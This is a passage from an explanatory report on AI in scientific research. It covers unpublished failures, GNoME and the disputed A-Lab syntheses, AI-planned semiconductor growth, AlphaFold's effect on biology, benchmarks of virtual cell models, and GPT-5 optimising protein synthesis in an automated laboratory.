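Bisht and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't isolate it, because the models also learned from much of the same literature. The experiment also sampled responses separately, so a system that shows agents the earlier proposals and asks for something different might do better. Co-Scientist's Proximity agents provide some of the information needed for this. Bisht and colleagues doubt that such systems can help much, because criticism and ranking only reorder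 ideas that the underlying model was already likely to produce.

Pushing a model away from familiar ideas also has a drawback. Google DeepMind's researchers found that agents tuned for caution drift towards what is already known, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes. When each test takes weeks, the extra mistakes waste a lot of time.

### Failures and know-how that nobody published

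Language models learn mostly from what scientists publish, and scientists rarely publish experiments that didn't work. Several laboratories may have tried an idea and dropped it without publishing the result, so a model trained on every paper can still propose it. Suppose that one in a hundred of a model's proposals is right, and that half of the hundred have already failed somewhere. If a record of those failures let scientists skip them, one in fifty of the remaining proposals would be right, and finding it would take about half as many experiments on average.

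Such records can be useful even when they come from a single laboratory. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which researchers trained a machine-learning model on chemists' unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The conditions the model chose for making new compounds succeeded more often than those chosen by experienced chemists.

Papers also leave out tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may know that a reagent from one supplier behaves oddly, or notice that a result looks too clean. An agent without this knowledge can propose a sound experiment that fails for reasons no paper mentions.

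One attempt to supply it uses "skills", text files that tell an agent how to carry out a particular task. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at Google DeepMind, has written parts of her own research process into such files. Laboratories can also give agents access to old notebooks. But a text file can hold only what someone can write down, so Bisht and colleagues recommend video recordings of laboratory work with comments from experienced researchers. They admit these would be expensive to make and hard to standardise.

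For failures, they propose a public register in which AI systems record every hypothesis before testing it. An agent could do this automatically, and the register would show which ideas others had already tried. The register would work only if laboratories also reported the results. Another problem is that AI systems may already be proposing hypotheses faster than anyone can test them.

Even in a complete record, a failed experiment may mean that the idea was wrong or that someone let the cells get too warm. It can therefore be right to return to an abandoned approach, as in Wu's model. A register that recorded only "failed" would discourage this, so it would also need to include the temperatures, doses and timings, which robots can log more consistently than people do.

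Agents would also have to take the failures into account. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases.

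## New materials: GNoME, the A-Lab and the step from prediction to sample

Chemists looking for new materials can use a program to estimate whether a crystal would hold together before anyone tries to make it, a test that biologists mostly lack. A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern, like the silicon in a chip. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published hundreds of thousands of new crystals that its GNoME system had found by calculation. That month, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made dozens of predicted compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon argued that none of the A-Lab's compounds was new.

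### How GNoME found its candidates

Researchers usually calculate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the quantum mechanics of its electrons. A DFT calculation costs much less than an experiment, but the method is too slow to run on every possible combination of elements. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), the paper on GNoME, reports that experiments had produced 20,000 crystals that are stable according to such calculations. Swapping elements in known crystals had raised the total to 48,000.

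GNoME, short for "graph networks for materials exploration", put a neural network in front of the DFT calculations:

1. A program generates candidates. It either swaps some or all of the atoms of an element in a known crystal, or starts from a chemical formula alone.
2. The network, which treats atoms as points and links each one to its neighbours, predicts the energy of each candidate.
3. DFT calculates the energy of the most promising ones.
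4. The results, good and bad, go into the training data, and the next round starts with a better network.

When the network was given the proposed arrangement of atoms, fewer than 6% of the crystals it selected early on turned out to be stable. After six rounds, more than 80% did, so finding a stable crystal took one or two DFT calculations instead of about seventeen. When the network was given only a formula, the share rose from under 3% to 33%. Compute improved the predictions as well as increasing their number, because every failed calculation became training data, whereas most failed laboratory experiments are never published.

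### What "stable" means

A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known substances with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The measure is

decomposition energy = *E*(candidate) − *E*(best competing mixture),

with both energies counted per atom. A negative value means that the candidate is stable.

Suppose the pure elements A and B have an energy of zero, and a known compound AB has an energy of −1 electronvolt (eV) per atom. A candidate compound A₃B is then compared with a mixture that has half of its atoms in AB and half in pure A, and so has an energy of −0.5 eV per atom. If the candidate's energy is −0.6 eV per atom, it is stable. If it is −0.45, the candidate is 50 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom above the mixture and could release energy by splitting into A and AB. The lowest energies across all compositions form a boundary called the convex hull.

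Whether a crystal counts as stable depends on which competing materials are known. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable against everything in the earlier databases. But many of them also compete with each other, and only 381,000 remained stable once all the new crystals were included in the comparison.

Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's stable structures. This shows that the method can pick out real compounds, but we can't use this number to estimate what share of the others chemists could make, because it leaves out failed attempts.

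Stability in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a usable material. Diamond isn't stable at ordinary pressure, because graphite has a lower energy, but it turns into graphite too slowly to matter. And a stable crystal can be very hard to make if its ingredients first form another compound that doesn't react further. The calculations also assume absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal, in which each element has its own positions. In real crystals, two elements are often distributed randomly over the same positions.

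A low energy also doesn't make a crystal useful, or new in an interesting way. Replacing one rare-earth metal with its neighbour in the periodic table gives a new formula but often almost the same material. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once.

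### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

The A-Lab tested how many predicted compounds a laboratory could make with little human help. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, chose targets on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. They took the energies from the Materials Project, a public database, and cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's.

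For each target, a model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes by analogy with similar compounds, and another model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm proposed a new recipe, using calculated energies and reactions observed in the lab's earlier experiments.

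The corrected A-Lab paper reports that the lab made 36 of its 57 target materials. It tried 353 recipes, and only 30% of them produced their target. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 30 of the 36 materials, and an algorithm that learned from failed attempts found recipes for the other six.

That algorithm raised the yield of one compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen by about 70%. The original ingredients first formed two intermediate compounds, and turning those into the target would have released only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom for the last step.

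Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relation between a target's decomposition energy, a measure of its stability, and whether the A-Lab could make it. They had excluded clearly unstable compounds in advance, so the result applies only to plausible candidates. Of the 17 clear failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Two of those targets formed when people reground the samples and heated them to higher temperatures, a routine step that the robots' software couldn't select. In one other case an ingredient evaporated, and in another the sample melted and formed a glass.

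Three more failures probably came from errors in the calculations. In one case, DFT wrongly predicted that LaMnO₃, a well-known compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen, was highly unstable. Ruling out this competing compound made another compound of the same elements, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable, but every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead.

At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one such lab would need about 310 years to attempt all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals. Chemists could skip most of the list if they could predict which crystals have a workable recipe and a property they want. Better predictions of stability would save little time.

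### How many of the products were new?

The original A-Lab paper claimed more than the corrected version, reporting 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Reviews such as *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* and *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* repeat that count.

The dispute turns on how the A-Lab identified its products. X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal only at certain angles θ, which satisfy

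*n*λ = 2*d* sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers of atoms and *n* is a whole number. The resulting pattern of peaks works like a fingerprint. The A-Lab had no measured fingerprints for its targets, so it calculated them from the predicted structures. Two machine-learning models then worked out which compounds could explain the peaks in each sample, and a program adjusted the calculated pattern to check the fit, a procedure known as Rietveld refinement.

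A group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University examined each product and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They considered the automated fits unreliable and thought about two thirds of the products were probably known disordered versions of the predicted crystals. An ordered crystal and its disordered version can have very similar X-ray patterns, especially when the elements that trade places scatter X-rays about equally.

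Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted early on that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The formal correction did not appear until January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They had also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the result.

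| | Targets | Counted as made | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 58 | 41 | 71% |
| Without a compound that was in the training data by mistake | 57 | 40 | 70% |
| Without four whose X-ray patterns were inconclusive | 57 | 36 | 63% |

Most of the A-Lab's reported syntheses still stand after the correction, but the correction does not give the number of materials that were new to science. The corrected paper also counts a synthesis as successful if the product is a partly disordered version of the target. The A-Lab can therefore count a sample as a success even when its critics consider it a long-known material. Distinguishing between making a material and discovering one resolves much of the disagreement.

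Identification errors in such a system tend to inflate the count of successes. If the software wrongly reports a failure, the A-Lab tries another recipe and may still find the target, but a false success can end the search and is added to the count. Suppose a target can't be made, and the software has a 3% chance of wrongly seeing it in any one sample. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target, which would give a 17% chance of at least one false success.

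That calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it treats the mistakes as independent. If a known compound has almost the same X-ray pattern as the target, the software is likely to confuse the two every time, so repeating the experiment won't reveal the error. The mistake can also affect later experiments, because the A-Lab uses the reactions it has identified to decide which recipes to skip. A different kind of measurement, or an expert who considers what else the sample could be, is a better safeguard than more samples.

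### Growth recipes from Gemini

More recent work has focused on the recipes for making materials. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026), Schmidgall and colleagues described an extended version of Google's Co-Scientist that plans experiments as well as proposing hypotheses. Haozhe Wang's laboratory at Duke University tested it on semiconductors only a few atoms thick. Laboratories grow these by chemical vapour deposition, in which vapours react in a hot furnace and leave a thin layer on a surface. The result depends on the temperatures, the gas flow, the amount of each ingredient and the shape of the furnace.

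Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning model, adapted recipes to the laboratory's equipment within minutes. The laboratory then grew single layers of three semiconductors, MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂, each at the first attempt. *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026), an article in China Science News, reported that Wang's students had expected to spend several more months on trials. Kang Wenbin of the City University of Hong Kong told the newspaper that conventional self-driving laboratories find good conditions by running many experiments, while here the model inferred them from existing knowledge. If the result holds up, he said, this approach is more efficient by orders of magnitude.

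Three successes in three attempts are encouraging but compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 37%. It would also help to know how often an experienced person succeeds on the first attempt with the same furnace. Wang's doctoral research was on growing such materials at large scale, so his laboratory was not typical.

Crystals grown in the fast mode were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised recipes, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder. People still had to load the samples, and Schmidgall said it was unknown whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

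All three semiconductors were already well known, so the experiment tested making materials rather than discovering them. Wang's laboratory took longer on a less familiar task, growing an MXene, which it had never made before. MXenes are sheet-like materials, and this one consists mainly of titanium and carbon. The conventional route uses titanium tetrachloride, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with air. Co-Scientist suggested hexachloroethane instead, a powder that is fairly stable in air, and generated more than 200 recipes.

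After about 25 experiments, the researchers saw the X-ray peak they were looking for. Schmidgall and colleagues report only that the product has layers and shares key structural features with the MXene, and that its atomic structure still needs confirmation. Under the A-Lab's original standard, it might have counted as a success.

### What published recipes leave out

Choosing growth conditions takes months partly because published recipes are incomplete. In *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?*, Correa, Silva and colleagues (2026) checked how well papers describe two popular procedures. One was growing MoS₂ by chemical vapour deposition, the same material and general method as in Wang's furnace. The other was a 1951 method for making gold nanoparticles. A paper passed if it earned at least 75% of the points on a checklist of experimental details.

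Of 475 papers on MoS₂, 115 (24%) passed. Only about half gave the masses of the starting materials. About a quarter gave the dimensions of the furnace tube, and 16% gave the distance between the starting material and the surface where the crystal grows, although both affect how the vapour moves.

Only 19 of 458 papers on gold nanoparticles (4%) passed, partly because the checklist also failed papers that used purchased particles or a modified version of the standard method. Among the 276 papers that made the particles in the standard way, about 7% passed, which is still very low for a procedure that chemists regard as reliable. Only 7% of papers reported the acidity of the solution, although the method's inventor had pointed out its importance by 1952. Some gave the temperature shown on the hot plate, as high as 500 °C, instead of the temperature of the solution, which boils at around 100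 °C.

Correa and colleagues checked only the descriptions and didn't repeat any of the syntheses. The amount of detail in a recipe doesn't establish whether it works. They found just one MoS₂ paper that had comprehensively assessed whether the growth process was reproducible, so hardly anyone knows how often these recipes work.

A language model trained on every paper about MoS₂ still lacks the details those papers leave out. It can do better than a person with a few papers, because hundreds of incomplete recipes may together reveal which conditions usually occur in combination. Wang's team told the model what equipment the laboratory had, because many published results depend on a particular furnace or on the habits of the people using it. A compound nobody has made has no published recipes to combine. Consistent with this, the A-Lab's literature-based recipes worked more often when the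 target closely resembled a known compound.

### AI-proposed materials in 2026

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* also shows the gap between calculation and synthesis. In this benchmark, language models look for new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers could use to stack memory directly on top of processors without overheating. All seven models tested found candidates that passed the company's calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, averaging 4.0 per run, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 3.4. But only one candidate, found by GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. The company is trying to make the materials in its own laboratory.

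Other groups are automating work on either side of this gap. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish, which will mainly increase the supply of candidates. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an AI system that moves individual molecules into place, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

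An AI-driven robot in China stacked one-atom-thick sheets of graphene at the precise angle that makes them superconduct, as 北京日报 reported in *我国科学家实现二维量子材料异质结“AI造”* (2026). Physicists already knew that this arrangement superconducts, but the robot makes such delicate samples easier to produce. That could matter more to experimenters than another list of candidate materials.

None of these results has put an AI-proposed material into commercial use. How much AI has sped up materials research inside companies is also unclear, because the best-known study turned out to be unreliable. As Sun points out, the hard part is often making a material reliably a hundred times rather than once. Chipmakers also need high yields, good electrical contacts and devices that keep working for years, and Wang hopes to use AI on those problems too.

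## Data as the limit: AlphaFold and models of the cell

Researchers can use physics calculations to generate training data for neural networks that model crystals, but biologists seldom have that option. Models that predict a protein's shape or a cell's response to a drug have to be trained on laboratory measurements, which more compute can't produce. Google DeepMind could build AlphaFold because other people had spent about fifty years measuring protein structures. Several groups are now trying to build similar models of whole cells, but it is unclear whether the data they need exist yet.

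### Why protein structure yielded to compute

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. DNA sequencing can cheaply reveal the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape takes an experiment. Hill and Stein (2026) write in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that solving one structure takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more.

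A computer can't find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and checking ten trillion a second would take more than 10¹⁶ times the age of the universe. AlphaFold learned from examples instead, an approach that suited protein folding unusually well.

Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence is a well-defined problem. A given sequence usually folds into much the same shape each time, so each protein with a known structure supplies one input, the sequence, and one right answer, the shape.

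The answers were also in one public place, the Protein Data Bank, which began in the early 1970s and now holds about 250,000 entries. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure there before publishing a paper on it. RCSB PDB's *Economic Analysis* estimates that replacing the archive would cost more than $20 billion, based on 200,000 structures at $100,000 each. Many entries cover the same protein, and counting only the roughly 130,000 unique structures gives $13 billion.

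Evolution provided more data with little extra work. If two amino acids touch in a folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may keep working only if the other becomes smaller, so the two tend to change together across many species. By comparing the sequences of related proteins, a network can find such pairs and infer which parts of the chain lie close to each other. AlphaFold 2 therefore works nearly as well without a similar experimental structure to start from as with one.

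The field also had a regular blind test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected structures that laboratories had solved but not yet released, and teams have tried to predict them. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. Up to 2016, the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020, a level that the assessors had long considered as good as an experiment. Since the answers were still secret, the network couldn't have memorised them.

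### Cheap training, expensive data

John Jumper and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2021 that training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. At the public rental price then, about $1 an hour per core, that comes to roughly $34,000. The whole project cost far more, because it included salaries and many designs that didn't work. But RCSB PDB cites a 2017 estimate of $12 billion for the Protein Data Bank as it then was, the archive of structures used to train AlphaFold 2. Even if Google DeepMind spent $100 million on the project, the data would have cost 120 times as much.

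By July 2022, Google DeepMind had published structures predicted by the trained network for more than 200 million proteins. Determining them all by experiment would cost $20 trillion at $100,000 each, but that figure is a poor measure of the predictions' value, because nobody would have paid for most of those experiments.

### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold does not appear to have reduced the number of experiments done to determine protein structures. Hill and Stein counted the 61,638 structures that researchers deposited between 2017 and early 2024, after removing near-duplicates, and found no slowdown after July 2021, when the first large batch of predictions came out. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period relied on data from after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. There is no sign of a later drop either. RCSB PDB reports that the archive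 received more than 20,000 structures in 2025, and its *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026) reports another 5,306 in the first quarter of 2026.

Predictions don't fully replace experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes with a particular molecule attached. Hill and Stein add that structural biologists may prefer to keep doing what they are trained to do.

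AlphaFold did make the experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, researchers work out a protein's structure from the pattern of X-rays it scatters, which is much quicker if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. For proteins with no known relative in the archive, just under half of X-ray projects used this shortcut before AlphaFold. The share then rose by 21 percentage points, as predicted structures had become good enough to use as starting points.

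*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) used data on about 5 million papers, patents and protein structures to compare researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with similar researchers elsewhere in structural biology. The AlphaFold 2 group submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures but published only about 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind funded the study.

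A 45% gain among adopters can coexist with a flat total. If a fifth of the field adopted AlphaFold and it caused the whole gain, the total would rise by only 9%, which is easy to miss in figures that fluctuate from quarter to quarter. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that productive researchers may have been more likely to adopt the tool, so its effect on adopters' output could be much smaller than 45%.

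For research beyond structures, Hill and Stein had a better comparison. About 8% of the proteins in a curated database already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little for them, while for the other 92% it was new information. Hill and Stein compared how fast the number of papers about each group grew, leaving out papers that reported structures. Suppose papers on solved proteins rose from 100 to 110 and papers on unsolved ones from 10 to 13.4. The relative increase would be

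(13.4 / 10) / (110 / 100) − 1 ≈ 22%.

The estimated increase for unsolved proteins averaged 16% to 25% after the release and reached 35% to 40% by 2024. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, so it is a probable cause of the increase. But the increase was from a low base, since solved proteins had started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each. This method can't show whether biologists did more research in total or moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones.

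One of the new papers came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who studies how zebrafish sperm and eggs fuse. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known protein led her team to suspect that three sperm proteins join to recognise the egg, and experiments confirmed this.

### Why drugs have not followed

Hill and Stein repeated the comparison for tests of whether a chemical binds to a protein, an early step in drug discovery. They found no significant shift toward the newly predicted proteins in the first three years. The estimate is very uncertain, and drug companies keep many such tests secret.

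Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. Yet the researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold saw no significant increase in clinical citations. Google DeepMind (2025) mentions the first result but not the second in its account of AlphaFold's impact. If AlphaFold had made scientists' work much more useful to medicine, their clinical citations should have risen too, though such citations are so rare that the study could have missed a modest gain.

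A drug project needs more than a protein's structure. Before testing chemicals against a protein, researchers want evidence from cells and animals that it contributes to a disease. Most proteins without a known structure were poorly understood in other ways too. Even when a target is well understood, developing a drug takes time. Biologists solved the structure of a key HIV enzyme in 1989, and regulators approved the first drug against it in 1995, after shortening a process that usually takes 10 to 15 years.

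If a drug takes 12 years to develop and one of them goes into finding a protein's structure, removing that year makes the process 9% faster, by Amdahl's law. Many projects would gain less because they already had the structure or worked on other steps at the same time. A project could gain more if the structure led to a better molecule that avoided a failed clinical trial, but that benefit would take years to appear.

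### Predicting how a cell responds

The next target is the cell itself. A cell makes RNA copies of its active genes, and researchers can count the copies from thousands of genes in a single cell. They can also turn one gene down with a form of CRISPR and see how the activity of the others changes. A model that predicted the effects of such a "perturbation", or of a drug, would let biologists try out treatments without an experiment. It would be especially useful for cells that are hard to grow in a laboratory.

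This question is less well defined than protein folding. The answer depends on the type of cell, on how strongly and how long the researchers suppress the gene, and on what the cell was doing beforehand. Researchers could also suppress two genes together. About 20,000 genes form 200 million possible pairs, and each pair's effect can differ between cell types.

Counting RNA usually destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after treatment. Instead, they compare a group of treated cells with a group of untreated ones, and any other difference between the groups can look like an effect of the gene. Combining data from different laboratories adds more such differences, because laboratories may use different experimental methods, sequence different amounts of the RNA, or give the same gene different names. A model trained on the combined data can learn these differences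 as if they were biological.

Several companies and universities have trained large "foundation models" on measurements from millions of cells, hoping the models would learn general rules. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these models and two other neural networks. In one dataset, researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on the data for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half.

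The competing prediction was simple addition. If **y**₀ is the activity of every gene in untreated cells, and **y**_A and **y**_B are the activities after changing gene A or gene B alone, the prediction for changing both is

**y**_A + **y**_B − **y**₀.

A simple way to predict the effect of changing two genes is to add their separate effects. If changing gene A raises another gene's activity by 2 units and changing gene B lowers it by 1, changing both should raise it by 1. Every neural network did substantially worse than this method. Addition can't predict when the combined effect will differ from the sum, and that is the main reason to want a better model, but the networks rarely predicted those cases correctly either.

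When predicting the effects of perturbing single genes missing from the training data, none of the networks consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average of all the responses in training. The average does well partly because most genes barely react and many perturbations cause similar changes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but *Systema* found similar results on ten.

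The best approach was a linear model first trained on perturbations in a different type of cell. Foundation models had trained mainly on unperturbed cells, which helped very little. A bigger network didn't help either in the one case Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues checked, where a model did equally well with 4 layers and with 33.

### Do the simple methods still win?

*The Delta Gap* (November 2026) tested neural networks on a widely used dataset and reported that a trivial linear model beat them all. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes another linear model that beat three well-known networks at predicting responses in new cell lines.

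Some newer networks do better. *STRAND* (2026) presents a model that uses the DNA sequence around a gene. It scored 7.1 to 7.2 on a measure of how well predictions distinguish one perturbation from another, while a linear model stayed at the chance level of 5. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) also reports a network that beat several simple methods. In both cases, the people who built the network chose the comparison, which can make the test too easy. For example, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that the linear model in one earlier test appeared to predict no change for any new gene.

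The result also depends on how the models are scored. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that large models do better on some newer measures and concludes that "the jury is still out". A blind contest avoids some of these problems, and cell biology has had one since 2025. The first round had more than 300 final entries. A regression method from 1970 finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

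The second round, which ended in November 2026, was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) says that the organisers measured perturbations in six cell lines but released data only on the untreated cells. Three lines were for practice and three for the final ranking. Teams could train on any other data they had. The results below come from DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

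| Place | Team | Score | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina, a sequencing company | 0.440 | Its own Billion Cell Atlas, covering over 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.335 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
| 3 | X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.326 | Its own and outside data on over 37 million cells |

None of the top five teams relied on a foundation model alone. They took the measured effect of turning down the same gene in other cells and adjusted it for the new cell line. They could usually do this because 298 of the 300 genes in the test already appeared in data on two common cell lines. The contest therefore tested whether models could transfer known effects to new cells, and hardly tested whether they could predict the effect of turning down a gene for the first time.

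Even the transfer between cell lines worked poorly. The measured effects of turning down the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of only 0.55, but the ten best models in the practice round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. They captured what cells have in common but missed much of what makes each type different. The models also predicted too many effects. A perturbation in the practice data significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500, of which at most about 9% could be right. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said the models still added little to a real measurement from another cell line.

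The 2025 finding therefore still largely holds. Neural networks can now beat simple methods on some tests, but careful reuse of earlier experiments still scores well on the hardest public one.

### More data, or different data?

Illumina (2026) credits its atlas for its win. This supports the view that cell models mainly need more perturbation data of the kind laboratories already collect. But the atlas can't be the whole explanation, because Illumina also used a careful statistical method for weighing conflicting experiments. And Xaira, which had large private datasets, finished behind two people using public data. Rerunning Illumina's method without the atlas would show how much the data contributed.

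Others suspect that laboratories aren't yet measuring the right things. RNA counts don't show how much of each protein a cell contains, where the proteins are, or whether chemical changes have switched them on. Two cells with nearly the same RNA might therefore respond differently to the same drug, and no model given only RNA data could tell them apart.

A scaling curve would help decide between these views. In many areas of machine learning, the error falls with the amount of training data *N* roughly as

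error = *E* + *A* × *N*^(−β),

where *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. With β = 0.1, ten times as much data removes only 21% of the error above *E*, and halving it takes a thousand times as much. If *E* is low, collecting more of the same data will eventually work. If *E* is high, the models need new kinds of measurement.

Cell biology has no established curve of this kind for perturbations. *The Landscape of Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Ding, 2026) still lists scaling among the unsolved problems. Any such curve would also depend on what *N* counts. Measuring more cells after the same perturbation reduces random noise but gives a model no information about a new cell type. The contest suggests that covering more cell types would help more. Researchers could test the other view by adding protein measurements for cell lines they have already studied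 and checking whether predictions improve.

In October 2026, Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced a $1.8 billion effort to produce open data for models of the cell, including new measurement technology and datasets that combine several kinds of measurement. Some of that money had already been spent, because the effort draws on existing datasets that cost the US government more than $500 million. The full $1.8 billion is less than a tenth of the estimated cost of replacing the Protein Data Bank.

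### Getting more out of old data

Better models can sometimes substitute for new experiments. Between 2016 and 2020, the best CASP scores more than doubled. The Protein Data Bank grows by about 10% a year, so it would have grown by less than 50% in that time. Sequence databases grew too, but most of the improvement probably came from applying better networks and more compute to existing data.

There may be similar room for improvement with cells. *The Delta Gap* tested a method that predicts a new perturbation's effect by copying the effects of the most similar perturbations in the training data. It scored 0.211 when a neural network chose which perturbations to copy and 0.592 when the researchers chose them using the true effect. The training data therefore contained much better matches than the network found. The 0.592 is an upper bound, because some matches will look good only by chance.

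FlowState's second place is more practical evidence, because its two members spent much of their effort making other laboratories' data comparable. Language models could do some of that work, and they may already contain useful biological knowledge. Genentech (2026) built a benchmark from 1,920 public CRISPR experiments in which models rank genes by their effect on a cell. General-purpose language models beat both the models made for biology and those trained on the task, though all scored far below the estimated ceiling. Some of the language models' success may be recall, since the experiments were public and papers about them could have been in the training data.

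## Experiments as the limit: GPT-5 in Ginkgo's automated laboratory

When existing data aren't enough, someone has to run new experiments. In an automated laboratory, robots can run thousands of experiments designed by an AI system. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse a batch of results and design the next experiments, but each round took weeks.

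### Six rounds of protein recipes

Biologists usually make a protein by putting its DNA into living cells and growing the cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break open bacteria and keep the extract, or lysate, which still contains the machinery for making proteins. They add DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients to it. This gives results within about a day, but the best recipe is hard to predict because the ingredients affect each other.

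Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how GPT-5 searched for the recipe with the lowest cost per gram. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the brightness. Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes, with four copies of each recipe in tiny wells.
2. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out.
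3. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
4. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

The laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes in six rounds over six months. The baseline came from Michael Jewett's research group, which had used a standard statistical design to choose more than 1,200 recipes to test (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026, *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*). The table compares the group's best recipe with GPT-5's cheapest. The last three rows are calculated from the published yields and costs.

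| | Baseline | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 | −40% |
| Protein per litre | 2.39 g | 3.04 g | +27% |
| Cost per litre of mixture | $1,676 | about $1,280 | −23% |
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | about $1,530 | about $1,200 | −21% |
| Other ingredients, per litre | about $140 | about $80 | −45% |

People chose the problem and the goal, wrote all the programs that controlled the robots, and prepared and loaded the ingredients. They also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 proposed and retested the best recipes by hand in larger tubes.

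The saving applies to one protein. Smith and colleagues tried one of GPT-5's other good recipes on twelve more proteins. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. They didn't report results for the baseline recipe on the same twelve, so nobody knows whether GPT-5's recipe makes them more cheaply.

### How much did GPT-5 contribute?

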